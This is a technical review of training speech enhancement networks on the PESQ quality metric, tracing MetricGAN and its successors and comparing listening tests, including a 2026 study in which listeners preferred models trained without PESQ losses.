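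A real enhancement network has tens of thousands of cells to adjust in every clip, which gives it many more ways to leave the range where the predictor is reliable. Quality-Net's predictions were most reliable near the outputs of a conventionally trained network, where fine-tuning started and made its early gains. Spectral normalization and the bounded mask did not prevent the later decline. Spectral normalization limits how fast a prediction can change but does not make it correct, and a mask between 0 and 1 can still remove speech.

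Freezing the predictor makes this worse because no new PESQ measurements correct its errors during training. If it scores a distortion too highly, every update can push the output further towards that distortion. The handwritten surrogates are frozen too, but their errors come from known simplifications of PESQ's own steps, while a learned predictor can make any error that its training data did not rule out.

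The decline is easy to detect by running the official PESQ program on the outputs. Stopping training when the true score peaks keeps the early gain but prevents further improvement. For the score to keep improving, the predictor must be trained on true scores for the enhancement network's current outputs, so MetricGAN keeps retraining it.

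## How does MetricGAN work, and what did its successors change?

MetricGAN borrows its training scheme from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair two neural networks. In an ordinary conditional GAN for speech enhancement, the generator $G$ is the enhancement network, which turns noisy speech $y$ into an estimate $\hat{x}=G(y)$ of the clean speech $x$. The discriminator $D$ receives the noisy speech together with either the clean original or the generator's output. It learns to return 1 for the original ("real") and 0 for the output ("fake"), while the generator learns to produce speech for which the discriminator returns a value near 1. The two losses are

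$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\left[(D(x,y)-1)^2 + D(\hat{x},y)^2\right]$$

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,(D(\hat{x},y)-1)^2\right] + \lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_1$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training clips and $\lambda$ is a small weight. The last term sums the absolute differences between the output and the clean speech.

Such a discriminator has no connection to PESQ, so it can separate real from fake by any trace that processing leaves, including traces that wouldn't affect the PESQ score or be noticed by a listener. When Fu and colleagues added one to a conventionally trained network, average PESQ fell from 2.033 to 2.002.

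### Predicting the score

In MetricGAN, the discriminator learns to predict the metric instead. Its target for a processed clip is the clip's true score, and its second input is the clean speech, which PESQ and STOI also use. If $Q'$ is the metric rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the losses become

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}\left[(D(x,x)-1)^2 + (D(\hat{x},x)-Q'(\hat{x},x))^2\right]$$

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}\left[(D(\hat{x},x)-s)^2\right]$$

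The first term of $L_D$ trains the discriminator to output 1 when clean speech is compared with itself. The target score $s$ is normally 1 as well. $L_G$ has no term that compares the output with the clean speech cell by cell, so the generator's loss depends entirely on the discriminator's prediction.

Training repeats three steps.

1. **Generate.** The enhancement network processes a set of noisy clips.
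2. **Relabel.** The official PESQ program scores the outputs, and the discriminator trains on those scores.
3. **Update the generator.** With the discriminator's weights fixed, training changes the generator's weights to bring the predicted score closer to $s$.

Suppose the enhanced cafeteria clip has a PESQ of 2.5. The raw scale runs from −0.5 to 4.5, so the rescaled score is (2.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.6. If the discriminator predicts 0.7, its loss on this clip is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, and the generator's loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The discriminator then trains on the true score, and its prediction drops to, say, 0.62. The generator's loss on the same output rises to about 0.14 because most of the overestimate is gone. A frozen predictor like Quality-Net would have kept overestimating the score.

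Relabelling reduces only the surrogate error, because no step of the loop involves a listener. Suppose listeners would give this clip a rating equivalent to 0.5. The discriminator first predicts 0.7, which is 0.2 too high. Half of that is surrogate error (0.7 − 0.6) and half is metric error (0.6 − 0.5). After perfect relabelling, the discriminator predicts 0.6, so the surrogate error is zero, but the metric error is still 0.1.

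In *Boosting Objective Scores of a Speech Enhancement Model by MetricGAN Post-processing*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2020) used MetricGAN to fine-tune a network they had trained conventionally. This raised PESQ from 2.966 to 3.104 and STOI from 0.932 to 0.946. But they noticed that the method could add high-frequency noise to the output, which they attribute to neither metric measuring differences at high frequencies. They therefore recommend the method mainly for networks that output a mask.

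The loop also extracts more information from each PESQ run than reinforcement learning does, because the discriminator turns a single score into a gradient for every cell and retains what it learned from earlier clips.

### Spectral normalization, the mask floor and the target score

The generator learns by following the discriminator's gradient, so the gradient has to be reasonably smooth. Each layer of the discriminator multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most the matrix's largest singular value. If each of the seven layers doubled a difference, a tiny change in the spectrogram could have 128 times the effect on the predicted score. Spectral normalization divides each matrix by its largest singular value, so no layer can enlarge a difference. Fu and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this constraint made the discriminator's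 training more stable.

The generator outputs a mask with a minimum gain of 0.05. This floor, an idea from Koizumi and colleagues, prevents musical noise. Musical noise is the short random tones that remain when a mask removes most noisy cells completely but leaves a few isolated ones. A gain of 0.05 lowers a cell's level by 26 dB. If the noisy magnitude in a pause is 3 and the clean magnitude is 0, the output cannot go below 0.15.

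The target $s$ can be set below 1. A low target trains the network to degrade speech, which can show what a metric responds to. Fu and colleagues also penalized gains far from 0.5, so the network had to reach the assigned score with as little change to the mask as possible. When they assigned low STOI scores, the speech gradually disappeared from the output. Low PESQ scores mostly made the output noisier, and removed some of the speech only when they were extremely low. Training reached low targets more easily than high ones because many more outputs sound bad than good.

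MetricGAN can also aim for several scores at once, with one discriminator per metric. Each round updates the generator using only the discriminator for the metric furthest from its target. If rescaled PESQ is 0.6 against a target of 0.8, and STOI is 0.8 against a target of 0.9, the next update uses the PESQ discriminator. All the discriminators are then retrained on the new outputs. Fu and colleagues tried this with PESQ and STOI on the highest-scoring tenth of their validation clips. They could move the two scores separately within limits, but training had difficulty converging for extreme combinations. PESQ and STOI tend to rise together, so some pairs of scores may be impossible to achieve.

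### MetricGAN's scores

The main comparison used TIMIT sentences with noises absent from the training data. The scores are averages over five signal-to-noise ratios, from −12 to 12 dB.

| Training of the same enhancement network | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|
| None (unprocessed speech) | 1.628 | 0.702 |
| Absolute error of the mask | 2.033 | 0.753 |
| The same plus an ordinary discriminator | 2.002 | 0.751 |
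| MetricGAN with PESQ as the metric | 2.133 | 0.760 |
| MetricGAN with STOI as the metric | 2.025 | 0.768 |

Each version of MetricGAN did best on the score it was trained to maximize. The PESQ version also raised STOI a little, but the STOI version scored slightly lower on PESQ than the conventional network. In a preference test, fifteen listeners chose the PESQ version over both baselines.

On VoiceBank-DEMAND, MetricGAN reached a PESQ of 2.86. Earlier GAN-based models had scored between 2.16 and 2.62, but they used other architectures. A fairer baseline is MetricGAN's own recurrent network trained on MSE, which scored 2.71 in a later experiment.

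### MetricGAN+

In 2021, Fu and colleagues raised the VoiceBank-DEMAND score to 3.15 with MetricGAN+, which keeps the loop and adds three techniques.

The first is to train the discriminator on noisy speech as well, by adding the term $(D(y,x)-Q'(y,x))^2$ to its loss. Kawanaka and colleagues introduced this to stabilize training. Many later models leave the term out, and de Oliveira and colleagues tested the discriminator from one such model on VoiceBank-DEMAND. For the model's own outputs, the kind of speech that the training loop had relabelled, it predicted an average PESQ of 3.34, close to the true 3.42. For the unprocessed noisy clips, it predicted 2.45, when the true score was 1.97.

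The second technique is to train the discriminator on a larger sample from the replay buffer, which stores outputs from earlier rounds with their true scores. A discriminator trained only on current outputs gradually loses accuracy on older ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In each epoch, the program generates outputs for 100 clips, adds them to the buffer, and retrains the discriminator on a random share of everything in it. MetricGAN+ raised this share from MetricGAN's 10% to 20%. PESQ reached 2.82 without a buffer, 3.02 at 10%, and 3.05 at 20%, with no further gain at 30%.

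The third is a learnable sigmoid, the function that turns the network's last internal value $t$ into a gain:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\beta}{1+e^{-\alpha t}}$$

An ordinary sigmoid has $\alpha=\beta=1$ and cannot produce a gain above 1. But the right gain is sometimes higher, because speech and noise can partly cancel. If the clean magnitude is 4 and noise of magnitude 0.5 arrives in the opposite phase, the noisy magnitude is 3.5 and the right gain is 1.14. MetricGAN+ therefore sets $\beta$ to 1.2, and it also learns a separate $\alpha$ for each frequency. Most of the learned values were near 0.5, which makes the curve less steep and keeps the gradient from vanishing near the curve's ends. At high frequencies the values were much larger than 1, so the mask there is almost binary. Fu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the training noises contain little energy at those frequencies, or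 because of PESQ itself.

The table adds one change at a time. CBAK is the composite estimate of how listeners would rate the background.

| Training | PESQ | CBAK |
|---|---|---|
| MetricGAN | 2.86 | 3.18 |
| Without normalizing the input spectrogram | 2.95 | 3.11 |
| Plus noisy speech for the discriminator | 3.02 | 3.23 |
| Plus a larger sample from the buffer | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Plus the learnable sigmoid (MetricGAN+) | 3.15 | 3.16 |

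Almost a third of the 0.29 gain in PESQ comes from dropping a preprocessing step, which is not one of the three techniques. CBAK did not rise, and ended below the 3.28 that the same recurrent network scored when trained on MSE. Fu and colleagues suspect the mask floor, which always leaves some noise behind. The floor can't be the whole explanation, because the version without a replay buffer had the same floor and a CBAK of 3.38. CBAK increases with PESQ, so the other measures in CBAK must have got worse as training on PESQ became more effective.

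### Better training data for the discriminator

The discriminator trains on noisy, enhanced and clean clips, few of which have scores in between. To fill this gap, *MetricGAN+/-* (Close, Hain and Goetze, 2022) adds a third network, the "de-generator", with the same design as the generator but a lower target score $w$. Its outputs join the discriminator's training set with their true PESQ scores. With $w=0.5$, PESQ on VoiceBank-DEMAND rose to 3.22, from 3.05 for the paper's own rerun of MetricGAN+.

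Degraded speech may account for little of this gain. When Close and colleagues set $w$ to 1, which made the third network a second enhancement network, PESQ still reached 3.20. PESQ reached 3.17 when they dropped the third network and doubled the share of the buffer instead. The discriminator seems to benefit from more examples and greater variety, whether or not the examples fill the gap in scores.

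The difference was larger on real recordings from CHiME-3, a dataset recorded in buses, cafes and streets. PESQ was 1.37 before processing, 1.54 after MetricGAN+ and 1.76 after MetricGAN+/-. But CSIG, the composite estimate for the speech signal, fell from 2.96 to 2.67 with MetricGAN+ and to 2.86 with MetricGAN+/-. Close and colleagues found that both models removed too little energy around 400 Hz, and that MetricGAN+/- removed even less than MetricGAN+. They suspect that the discriminator had not learned to penalize errors there.

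*Deep Noise Suppression With Non-Intrusive PESQNet Supervision* (2021) adapts a network for recognizing emotions in speech so that it estimates PESQ from the processed clip alone and no longer needs the clean speech. This predictor, PESQNet, outputs scores between 1.04 and 4.64, the range of wideband PESQ. It lets an enhancement network train on real recordings that have no clean version. PESQNet itself still has to learn from artificial mixtures, because the official PESQ program needs the clean original to compute the true scores.

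This first version improved real test recordings very little and did not raise PESQ on artificial ones. Xu and colleagues blame unstable training. In a second version they trained the two networks in alternate epochs, and updated the enhancement network only once per epoch, with the average gradient over all the data. They also kept a conventional loss next to the predicted score:

$$J = \alpha\, J_{\text{MSE}} + (1-\alpha)\left(\widehat{\text{PESQ}} - 4.64\right)^2$$

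This raised PESQ by about 0.1 on artificial mixtures and DNSMOS by 0.03 on real recordings. Before this stage of training, PESQNet's predictions for enhanced clips were off by 0.3 points on average, three times the PESQ gain. A predictor can evidently help training despite sizeable errors on single clips, as long as its predictions move in the right direction when the output changes.

### The metric as one loss among several

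After MetricGAN+, the highest scores came from stronger enhancement networks trained on several losses at once, one of them from a PESQ discriminator.

CMGAN, by Abdulatif, Cao and Yang (2022), in *CMGAN*, builds its generator from conformers. These are blocks that combine attention, which relates distant parts of a recording to one another, with convolution, which picks up local patterns. One conformer works along time and the next along frequency. The network then splits into two branches. The first estimates a mask for the magnitudes. The second adds a correction to the complex spectrogram, which represents magnitude and phase together, so the output no longer has to keep the noisy phase. The generator's loss is

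$$L_G = L_{\text{TF}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{metric}} + L_{\text{time}}$$

where $L_{\text{TF}}$ measures errors in the spectrogram, $L_{\text{time}}$ measures errors in the waveform, and $L_{\text{metric}}$ is MetricGAN's generator loss with $s=1$. The three terms have very different natural sizes, and Abdulatif and colleagues chose the weights to make them about equally important.

CMGAN reached a PESQ of 3.41. It scored 3.28 with an ordinary real-or-fake discriminator and 3.24 with no discriminator, which is still higher than MetricGAN+. The other losses can lower PESQ. When Abdulatif and colleagues removed the waveform loss, PESQ rose to 3.45, but the signal-to-noise ratio averaged over short segments fell from 11.1 to 9.7 dB.

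Lu, Ai and Ling (2023), in *MP-SENet*, kept the conformers and had the network predict phase directly, in parallel with the magnitude mask. Phase is an angle, which makes ordinary losses misleading: 359° and 1° look 358° apart but differ by only 2°. MP-SENet's phase loss subtracts full turns before measuring the difference. The complete loss has five parts:

$$L_G = 0.2\,L_{\text{time}} + 0.9\,L_{\text{magnitude}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{complex}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{metric}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{phase}}$$

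MP-SENet raised PESQ to 3.50. The score fell to 3.39 without the metric discriminator and to 3.31 when the output kept the noisy phase. Replacing the learnable sigmoid, which MP-SENet inherited from MetricGAN+, lowered it to 3.40, about the same drop as removing the discriminator. *Explicit Estimation of Magnitude and Phase Spectra in Parallel* (2023) describes an extended version and puts its PESQ 0.61 points above that of PHASEN, an older model that scored 2.99, which implies a score of about 3.60. Later comparisons often list only the original version's 3.50.

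*An Investigation of Incorporating Mamba for Speech Enhancement* (Chao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SEMamba, which replaces MP-SENet's conformers with Mamba blocks. Mamba reads a sequence step by step and carries forward a compact summary, and what it keeps depends on the input. SEMamba runs it in both directions. With MP-SENet's losses, SEMamba reached a PESQ score of 3.52 with about 12% fewer arithmetic operations than MP-SENet. Adding a consistency loss raised the score to 3.55. A network can output a spectrogram that no waveform has, and converting such a spectrogram to sound and back changes it. The consistency loss penalizes that change.

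Chao and colleagues then added perceptual contrast stretching, which exaggerates differences in magnitude, most strongly in the frequency bands that matter most to hearing. *Perceptual Contrast Stretching on Target Feature for Speech Enhancement* (Chao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) had introduced it as a change to the training targets, so a network learns to produce a stretched version of the clean speech. It raised SEMamba's PESQ to 3.69 but lowered its CBAK from 3.95 to 3.63.

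Experiments with and without a metric loss show how much it improves each of these models' scores on VoiceBank-DEMAND. The SEMamba results come from de Oliveira and colleagues, who retrained the model both ways and got lower scores than the published one.

| Model | PESQ without the metric loss | PESQ with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricGAN+ (compared with MSE) | 2.71 | 3.15 | 0.44 |
| CMGAN | 3.24 | 3.41 | 0.17 |
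| MP-SENet | 3.39 | 3.50 | 0.11 |
| SEMamba, retrained | 3.35 | 3.42 | 0.07 |

The first row somewhat overstates the effect, because MetricGAN+ also has the learnable sigmoid. Even so, the metric loss has added less and less as the networks improved, and most of the progress since 2021 has come from architecture and the other losses. On the mismatched recordings of EARS-WHAM, the metric loss lowered SEMamba's PESQ from 2.21 to 2.16. Across both datasets, listeners preferred the version trained without it.

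### The highest scores of 2025 and 2026

The PESQ discriminator remains in common use. *Multirate State Space Models for End-to-End Processing* (2026) gives it a weight of 0.05, alongside two spectrogram losses. Networks have also become much smaller for a given score. The smallest model in *QC-GAN* (2026) has 35,000 parameters and a PESQ of 3.23, higher than MetricGAN+'s.

The highest scores now come from handwritten PESQ losses. In *HAMMER*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) dropped the discriminator, although Fu had led the work on MetricGAN. They started from a differentiable version of PESQ and softened the thresholds that block its gradient. PESQ ignores loudness differences too small to hear, but HAMMER's loss counts 5% of them, so they still produce a gradient. The loss also replaces the jump in PESQ's penalty for added sound with a gradual transition.

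HAMMER reaches a PESQ score of 3.69, or 3.79 with contrast stretching applied afterward as a separate step. Most of its improvement over SEMamba comes from a new network architecture, designed to pick up the regular harmonics of the voice. Replacing SEMamba's discriminator with the softened loss raised PESQ from 3.55 to 3.58, and the new architecture raised it to 3.69.

HAMMER also trains on the log-likelihood ratio (LLR), which compares the broad spectral shape of the output with that of the clean speech. LLR is used to compute CSIG and COVL, two of the composite scores that Chen and colleagues report. In de Oliveira and colleagues' data, PESQ and LLR, both of which HAMMER trains on, together account for more than 99% of the variation in each of these scores.

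Diffusion models, which normally clean a recording in many small steps, produced the other top scores. *Robust One-step Speech Enhancement via Consistency Distillation* (Xu, Yan and Kleijn, 2025) trained a network, ROSE-CD, to do the work of a 30-step model in one step, and added losses from torch-pesq and SI-SDR. The table ranks the leading results on VoiceBank-DEMAND, with SI-SDR where a paper gives it. The unprocessed speech has a PESQ of 1.97 and an SI-SDR of 8.4 dB.

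| Model | PESQ | SI-SDR | How training raises PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSE-CD, PESQ loss only (2025) | 3.99 | 0.4 dB | torch-pesq added to the distillation loss |
| HAMMER with contrast stretching (2026) | 3.79 | – | softened PESQ loss and LLR, with spectrogram and waveform losses |
| SB-SGMSE+, high PESQ weight (2025) | 3.73 | 7.7 dB | torch-pesq added to a diffusion model's loss |
| HAMMER (2026) | 3.69 | – | as above |
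| Mamba-Former (2026) | 3.64 | – | discriminator |
| MH-SENet (2025) | 3.62 | – | discriminator |
| ZipEnhancer (2025) | 3.61 | – | discriminator |
| ROSE-CD, complete (2025) | 3.49 | 17.8 dB | torch-pesq and SI-SDR losses |

Xu, Yan and Kleijn give the 3.99 as their state-of-the-art result, but it comes from a variant trained with the PESQ loss and without the SI-SDR loss. That variant's output waveform is 8 dB further from the clean speech than the unprocessed recording is. This alone doesn't prove that the output sounds bad, but WV-MOS, a neural network that predicts listeners' ratings, gave the variant 2.31, compared with 4.13 for the same model before the PESQ loss. The PESQ loss had a weight of only 0.0005, so a small coefficient doesn't mean that a loss has little influence. Xu, Yan and Kleijn also kept the training checkpoint with the highest PESQ on the validation clips, which selects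 for PESQ a second time.

The complete ROSE-CD adds the SI-SDR loss, which lowers PESQ by half a point but raises SI-SDR to 17.8 dB and WV-MOS to 4.41.

Models can also differ much more on PESQ than on other scores. In *Teacher-Free Self-Distilled Consistency Trajectory Learning for Fast Speech Enhancement* (2026), a diffusion-type model trained with a PESQ loss scores 3.55 on PESQ, and the paper's own model scores 3.01. Their DNSMOS scores are close, at 3.54 and 3.51, and the paper's own model leads by 6 dB on SI-SDR. *Regularized Schrödinger Bridge via Distortion-Perception Perturbation for High-Fidelity Speech Enhancement* (2025) cautions that PESQ-guided training can directly favor MetricGAN+, MP-SENet and SEMamba when models are evaluated on PESQ.

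## Do listeners prefer models trained on PESQ?

Few researchers have run listening tests that compare two versions of the same network, one trained with a PESQ loss and one without. Without that comparison, a preference may come from the architecture, the training data or some other loss. Listeners preferred the version trained with the PESQ loss in the tests from 2018 and 2019, but they preferred the version without it in one from September 2026.

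### MetricGAN's preference tests

To test MetricGAN, Fu and colleagues trained one recurrent network in three ways. The first version minimized the absolute error of the mask, the second added an ordinary real-or-fake discriminator, and the third used only MetricGAN's loss, with PESQ as the metric. Fifteen listeners wearing headphones in a quiet room then compared the versions two at a time. Each listener heard 20 pairs of clips per comparison and picked the one that sounded better in each, giving 300 judgments per comparison.

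Listeners preferred the MetricGAN version to both conventional versions, with no overlap in the confidence intervals, but had no clear preference between the two conventional ones. The PESQ scores followed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that PESQ was a better training objective than mask error for that network. But the network was weak by later standards. It was trained on only 300 sentences, mixed with ten noises at five levels, and its output kept the noisy phase. In the heaviest noise, at −12 dB, mask-error training raised PESQ only from 0.97 to 1.06, and MetricGAN scored about 0.11 higher than that. In the lightest noise, at 12 dB, mask-error training already did well, and MetricGAN scored only 0.05 higher.

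In other early tests, listeners also preferred the networks trained with Quality-Net, PMSQE or the reinforcement learning method of Koizumi and colleagues.

The Quality-Net and Koizumi tests each compared a fine-tuned network with its own starting point, so listeners may have preferred the fine-tuned version because it had trained for longer. Xu and colleagues checked for this in their PESQNet experiments with a "placebo", a copy of the network that went through the same extra stage of training with its original loss. On artificial mixtures, the network scored 3.25 on PESQ before the extra stage, the placebo scored 3.26, and the version tuned with PESQNet scored 3.34. Longer training therefore explains almost none of the gain in that experiment. However, Xu and colleagues evaluated the placebo only with automatic scores, not with a listening test.

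### The 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge

A much larger listening test included a model tuned with MetricGAN. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (Reddy, Gopal and colleagues, 2020) describes Microsoft's 2020 noise suppression contest. Entrants processed 600 clips they had not seen before, half of them artificial mixtures and half real recordings. Crowdsourced listeners gave each processed clip ten ratings from 1 to 5, so each entry's average had a margin of error of about 0.02.

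Fu and colleagues entered a Transformer, a network built on attention, which they had first trained on absolute error and then fine-tuned with MetricGAN. It received these mean opinion scores:

| | Without reverberation | Real recordings | With reverberation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 3.32 | 2.97 | 2.78 | 3.01 |
| Microsoft's baseline | 3.49 | 3.00 | 2.64 | 3.03 |
| Transformer with MetricGAN | 3.63 | 3.18 | 2.83 | 3.21 |

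The entry clearly improved the recordings and beat the baseline. But listeners never rated the same Transformer without MetricGAN, so the contest can't show what the fine-tuning contributed. The PESQ scores, which do include that version, suggest that much of the improvement came before fine-tuning. On artificial mixtures, the baseline scored 2.69, and the Transformer scored 2.97 before fine-tuning and 3.10 after it, so about two thirds of its lead over the baseline came before MetricGAN.

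Sixteen of the 28 entries gained more than 0.20, and the best gained 0.60 in the first round of ratings. The entries differed in so many ways that we can infer little about MetricGAN from these gains.

A smaller test by Kawanaka and colleagues has the same gap. Nine listeners rated 20 clips from their PESQ-tuned network and from two older models, SEGAN and Deep Feature Loss, and gave the PESQ-tuned network higher ratings for speech and overall quality. But the network had already reached a PESQ of 2.73 before tuning, against 2.16 for SEGAN. Listeners did not hear that untuned version, which might also have been rated above the older models.

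Later papers on metric-trained models often have no listening test. Abdulatif and colleagues used DNSMOS scores for their "subjective evaluation" of CMGAN. They compared five models on four datasets, and MetricGAN+ came last on every one, although its PESQ on VoiceBank-DEMAND (3.15) is higher than that of PHASEN (2.99), another of the five. They suspect that MetricGAN+ raised PESQ at the expense of everything else, since its signal-to-noise ratio averaged over short segments was below 1 dB, compared with 1.7 dB for the unprocessed recordings. But CMGAN, which came first on all four datasets, also trains with a PESQ discriminator, at a small weight alongside other losses. The comparison therefore gives a reason to doubt training on PESQ alone, but doesn't show whether adding a PESQ loss to other losses helps.

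### The 2026 test: SB-SGMSE+

In 2026, de Oliveira and colleagues tested whether listeners prefer models trained on PESQ. They chose two strong models that use different kinds of PESQ loss and compared versions of each trained with and without that loss.

The first model is SB-SGMSE+, which Richter, de Oliveira and Gerkmann (2024) trained with a PESQ loss in *Investigating Training Objectives for Generative Speech Enhancement*. It is a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of diffusion models that starts from the noisy recording and moves towards clean speech in small steps. At each step the network predicts the finished clean speech, so training can score the prediction directly. The loss is

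$$L = \lVert F - X\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert \hat{x}-x\rVert_1 - \alpha_P\,\text{PESQ}(\hat{x},x)$$

$F$ is the predicted spectrogram and $X$ is the clean one. $\hat{x}$ and $x$ are the corresponding waveforms. The first two terms penalize errors in the spectrogram and the waveform. The third rewards a high score on torch-pesq, the differentiable version of PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues used three published versions of the model, with $\alpha_P$ set to 0, 0.0005 and 0.001.

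The second model is SEMamba, which learns from a PESQ discriminator like MetricGAN's. It was trained once with the discriminator and once without, and its other losses were kept in both versions.

All the versions were trained on VoiceBank-DEMAND, so its test set provided the matched data. The mismatched data were 886 mixtures from EARS-WHAM, with signal-to-noise ratios from −2.5 to 17.5 dB. Some of these mixtures are therefore noisier than any clip in VoiceBank-DEMAND.

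Twelve audio experts took the listening test in a soundproof booth, using the same headphones and volume setting, with all clips matched in loudness. Each expert heard 56 pairs of clips and chose the one with better overall quality in each pair. Eight pairs were for training or checking attention, which leaves 48 per person and 576 judgments in total. These covered four comparisons (three between versions of SB-SGMSE+ and one between versions of SEMamba) on two test sets, so each combination of comparison and test set received 72 judgments on average.

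The results for SB-SGMSE+ were:

| PESQ weight $\alpha_P$ | PESQ, matched | SI-SDR, matched | PESQ, mismatched | SI-SDR, mismatched | Listeners' preference (strength) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed speech | 1.97 | 8.44 dB | 1.24 | 5.36 dB | – |
| 0 | 2.91 | 19.43 dB | 1.85 | 12.67 dB | 0.534 |
| 0.0005 | 3.56 | 13.21 dB | 2.26 | 7.90 dB | 0.371 |
| 0.001 | 3.73 | 7.70 dB | 2.32 | 3.23 dB | 0.095 |

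The last column comes from a Bradley-Terry model, which turns the results of pairwise comparisons into one strength per competitor. If versions $i$ and $j$ have strengths $s_i$ and $s_j$, the estimated probability that a listener prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

For the version trained without PESQ against the one with the highest PESQ weight, this gives 0.534 / (0.534 + 0.095) = 0.85. Listeners would therefore choose the version without PESQ about 85% of the time, although its PESQ score on matched data is 0.82 points lower. They would choose it over the middle version 59% of the time, and the middle version over the high-weight one 80% of the time.

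On matched data, listeners split almost evenly between the middle version and the one without PESQ. On mismatched data, the version without PESQ won about 15 percentage points more of its comparisons than it had on matched data. The middle version's win rate stayed about the same, so the high-weight version's must have fallen by a similar amount.

The problem here is PESQ itself, not its differentiable copy. The model was trained with torch-pesq, but the PESQ values in the table come from the standard program, and they rose on both test sets. Surrogate error therefore did not prevent the model from reaching a higher PESQ. But the sound did not improve, which is metric error.

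SI-SDR gave some indication of the problem, because with the highest PESQ weight the output waveform was further from the clean speech than the unprocessed recording was, on both test sets. Richter and colleagues had noticed the same loss of SI-SDR in 2024 and found that smaller weights gave a better balance. They still concluded, without a listening test, that the PESQ loss improved perceptual quality, partly because POLQA, the successor to PESQ, rose from 4.15 without the PESQ loss to 4.25 with the middle weight. POLQA also favored the middle version on both test sets in the 2026 measurements, so it did not predict which version listeners would prefer.

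Speech recognizers also did worse on the high-weight version. De Oliveira and colleagues measured the percentage of words that two recognizers got right. On mismatched data, QuartzNet got 67.2% of the words in the unprocessed recordings, 70.5% after enhancement without PESQ, and 68.0% after enhancement with the highest PESQ weight, so the PESQ loss undid most of the benefit. Parakeet, the stronger recognizer, did best on the unprocessed recordings. Its accuracy was 86.4% after enhancement without PESQ and 83.3% with the highest PESQ weight. Recognizers and people make different mistakes, but these results suggest that the processing damaged some of the speech.

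### The 2026 test: SEMamba

The PESQ discriminator changed SEMamba much less:

| | Matched, without | Matched, with | Mismatched, without | Mismatched, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 3.35 | 3.42 | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| POLQA | 4.44 | 4.43 | 3.26 | 3.14 |
| SI-SDR | 20.11 dB | 19.70 dB | 12.06 dB | 9.96 dB |
| Words correct (QuartzNet) | 94.3% | 94.5% | 74.0% | 72.7% |

On matched data, the two versions scored nearly the same and listeners were almost evenly divided. On mismatched data, the version with the discriminator scored worse on all four measures, including PESQ, and listeners' preference for the version without it was about 15 percentage points higher than on matched data. A binomial test on the SEMamba comparisons gave p = .030, meaning that a result at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time if listeners had no preference.

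SEMamba failed in a different way from SB-SGMSE+. On mismatched data, the discriminator lowered SEMamba's PESQ scores, and listeners also judged its output to be worse. The PESQ scores were therefore accurate for these outputs, but training on PESQ had not produced a model that scored well on new recordings.

De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the discriminator generalized poorly because it had learned only from VoiceBank-DEMAND, which is small and covers a narrow range of noise levels. Its predictions were much less accurate on EARS-WHAM. The discriminator isn't used after training, so this inaccuracy can't affect the output directly. More likely, the discriminator had learned what raises PESQ on VoiceBank-DEMAND in particular, and this led SEMamba to process speech in ways that do not work elsewhere. A handwritten loss like torch-pesq has no training data to overfit, which may be why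 SB-SGMSE+ kept its PESQ gain on both test sets.

The evidence against SEMamba's discriminator is weaker than the evidence against a heavy PESQ weight in SB-SGMSE+. If the judgments were evenly spread, about 144 concerned SEMamba, and a p-value of .030 would mean that the experts preferred the version without the discriminator only about 59% of the time. The binomial test also assumes that the judgments are independent, but each expert judged many pairs and several experts heard the same clips, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The retrained model with the discriminator scored 3.42 on matched data, below the published 3.55, so it may not show the method at its best.

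Even so, the listening test shows no sign of a benefit. If training with the discriminator made SEMamba sound better, listeners should have at least slightly preferred the result on matched data, where the discriminator did raise PESQ.

### Why do the early and recent tests disagree?

The table lists the tests that compared two versions of the same network trained with different objectives. The PESQ changes are only roughly comparable, because the Koizumi and MetricGAN tests used PESQ's raw scale and the 2026 study used the wideband scale.

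| Model | Trained without PESQ on | Change in PESQ | Listeners | Preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koizumi and colleagues (2018) | probability of the clean speech | +0.11 | 16 | with PESQ |
| Quality-Net (2019) | MSE | +0.10 | 15 | with PESQ |
| MetricGAN (2019) | mask error | +0.10 | 15 | with PESQ |
| SB-SGMSE+, high weight (2026) | spectrogram and waveform errors | +0.82 matched, +0.47 mismatched | 12 experts | without PESQ |
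| SEMamba (2026) | several spectrogram and waveform losses | +0.07 matched, −0.05 mismatched | 12 experts | without PESQ |

The size of the PESQ gain doesn't predict whether listeners will prefer a model. They liked models with gains of 0.1 in the early tests but disliked one with a gain of 0.8 in 2026.

One likely reason is that the early networks left more noise for a PESQ loss to remove. Leftover noise lowers both PESQ and listeners' ratings, so when there is plenty of it, removing it can raise both. Koizumi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In a clip mixed at 0 dB, tuning on PESQ removed more noise but added some distortion. Their listeners heard clips with milder noise, at 6 dB, and rated the tuned network higher for both background and speech. SB-SGMSE+ and SEMamba already remove most of the noise on matched data without a PESQ loss. Raising their PESQ further may require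 changes that improve the score but that listeners don't like.

This can't be the full explanation. The mismatched recordings leave more room for improvement, so a PESQ loss should have helped more there, but listeners favored it even less. SEMamba's discriminator may have failed on unfamiliar recordings, but that does not explain the result for SB-SGMSE+, whose PESQ scores rose on them.

The networks also differ in what they can do to a recording. MetricGAN's mask had gains between 0.05 and 1, so it could turn parts of the recording down but never up. SB-SGMSE+ outputs a complete spectrogram and can add sounds that were not in the recording. SEMamba builds on the design of MP-SENet, in which Lu and colleagues let the mask reach 2 on magnitudes raised to the power 0.3. Undoing that compression gives a maximum gain of $2^{1/0.3}$, or about 10. Being able to amplify or add sound helps a network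 restore speech that noise has partly cancelled, but it also gives a network trained with a PESQ loss more ways to raise its score. Fu and colleagues had a similar worry about added noise, so they advised using MetricGAN fine-tuning mainly on networks that output a mask.

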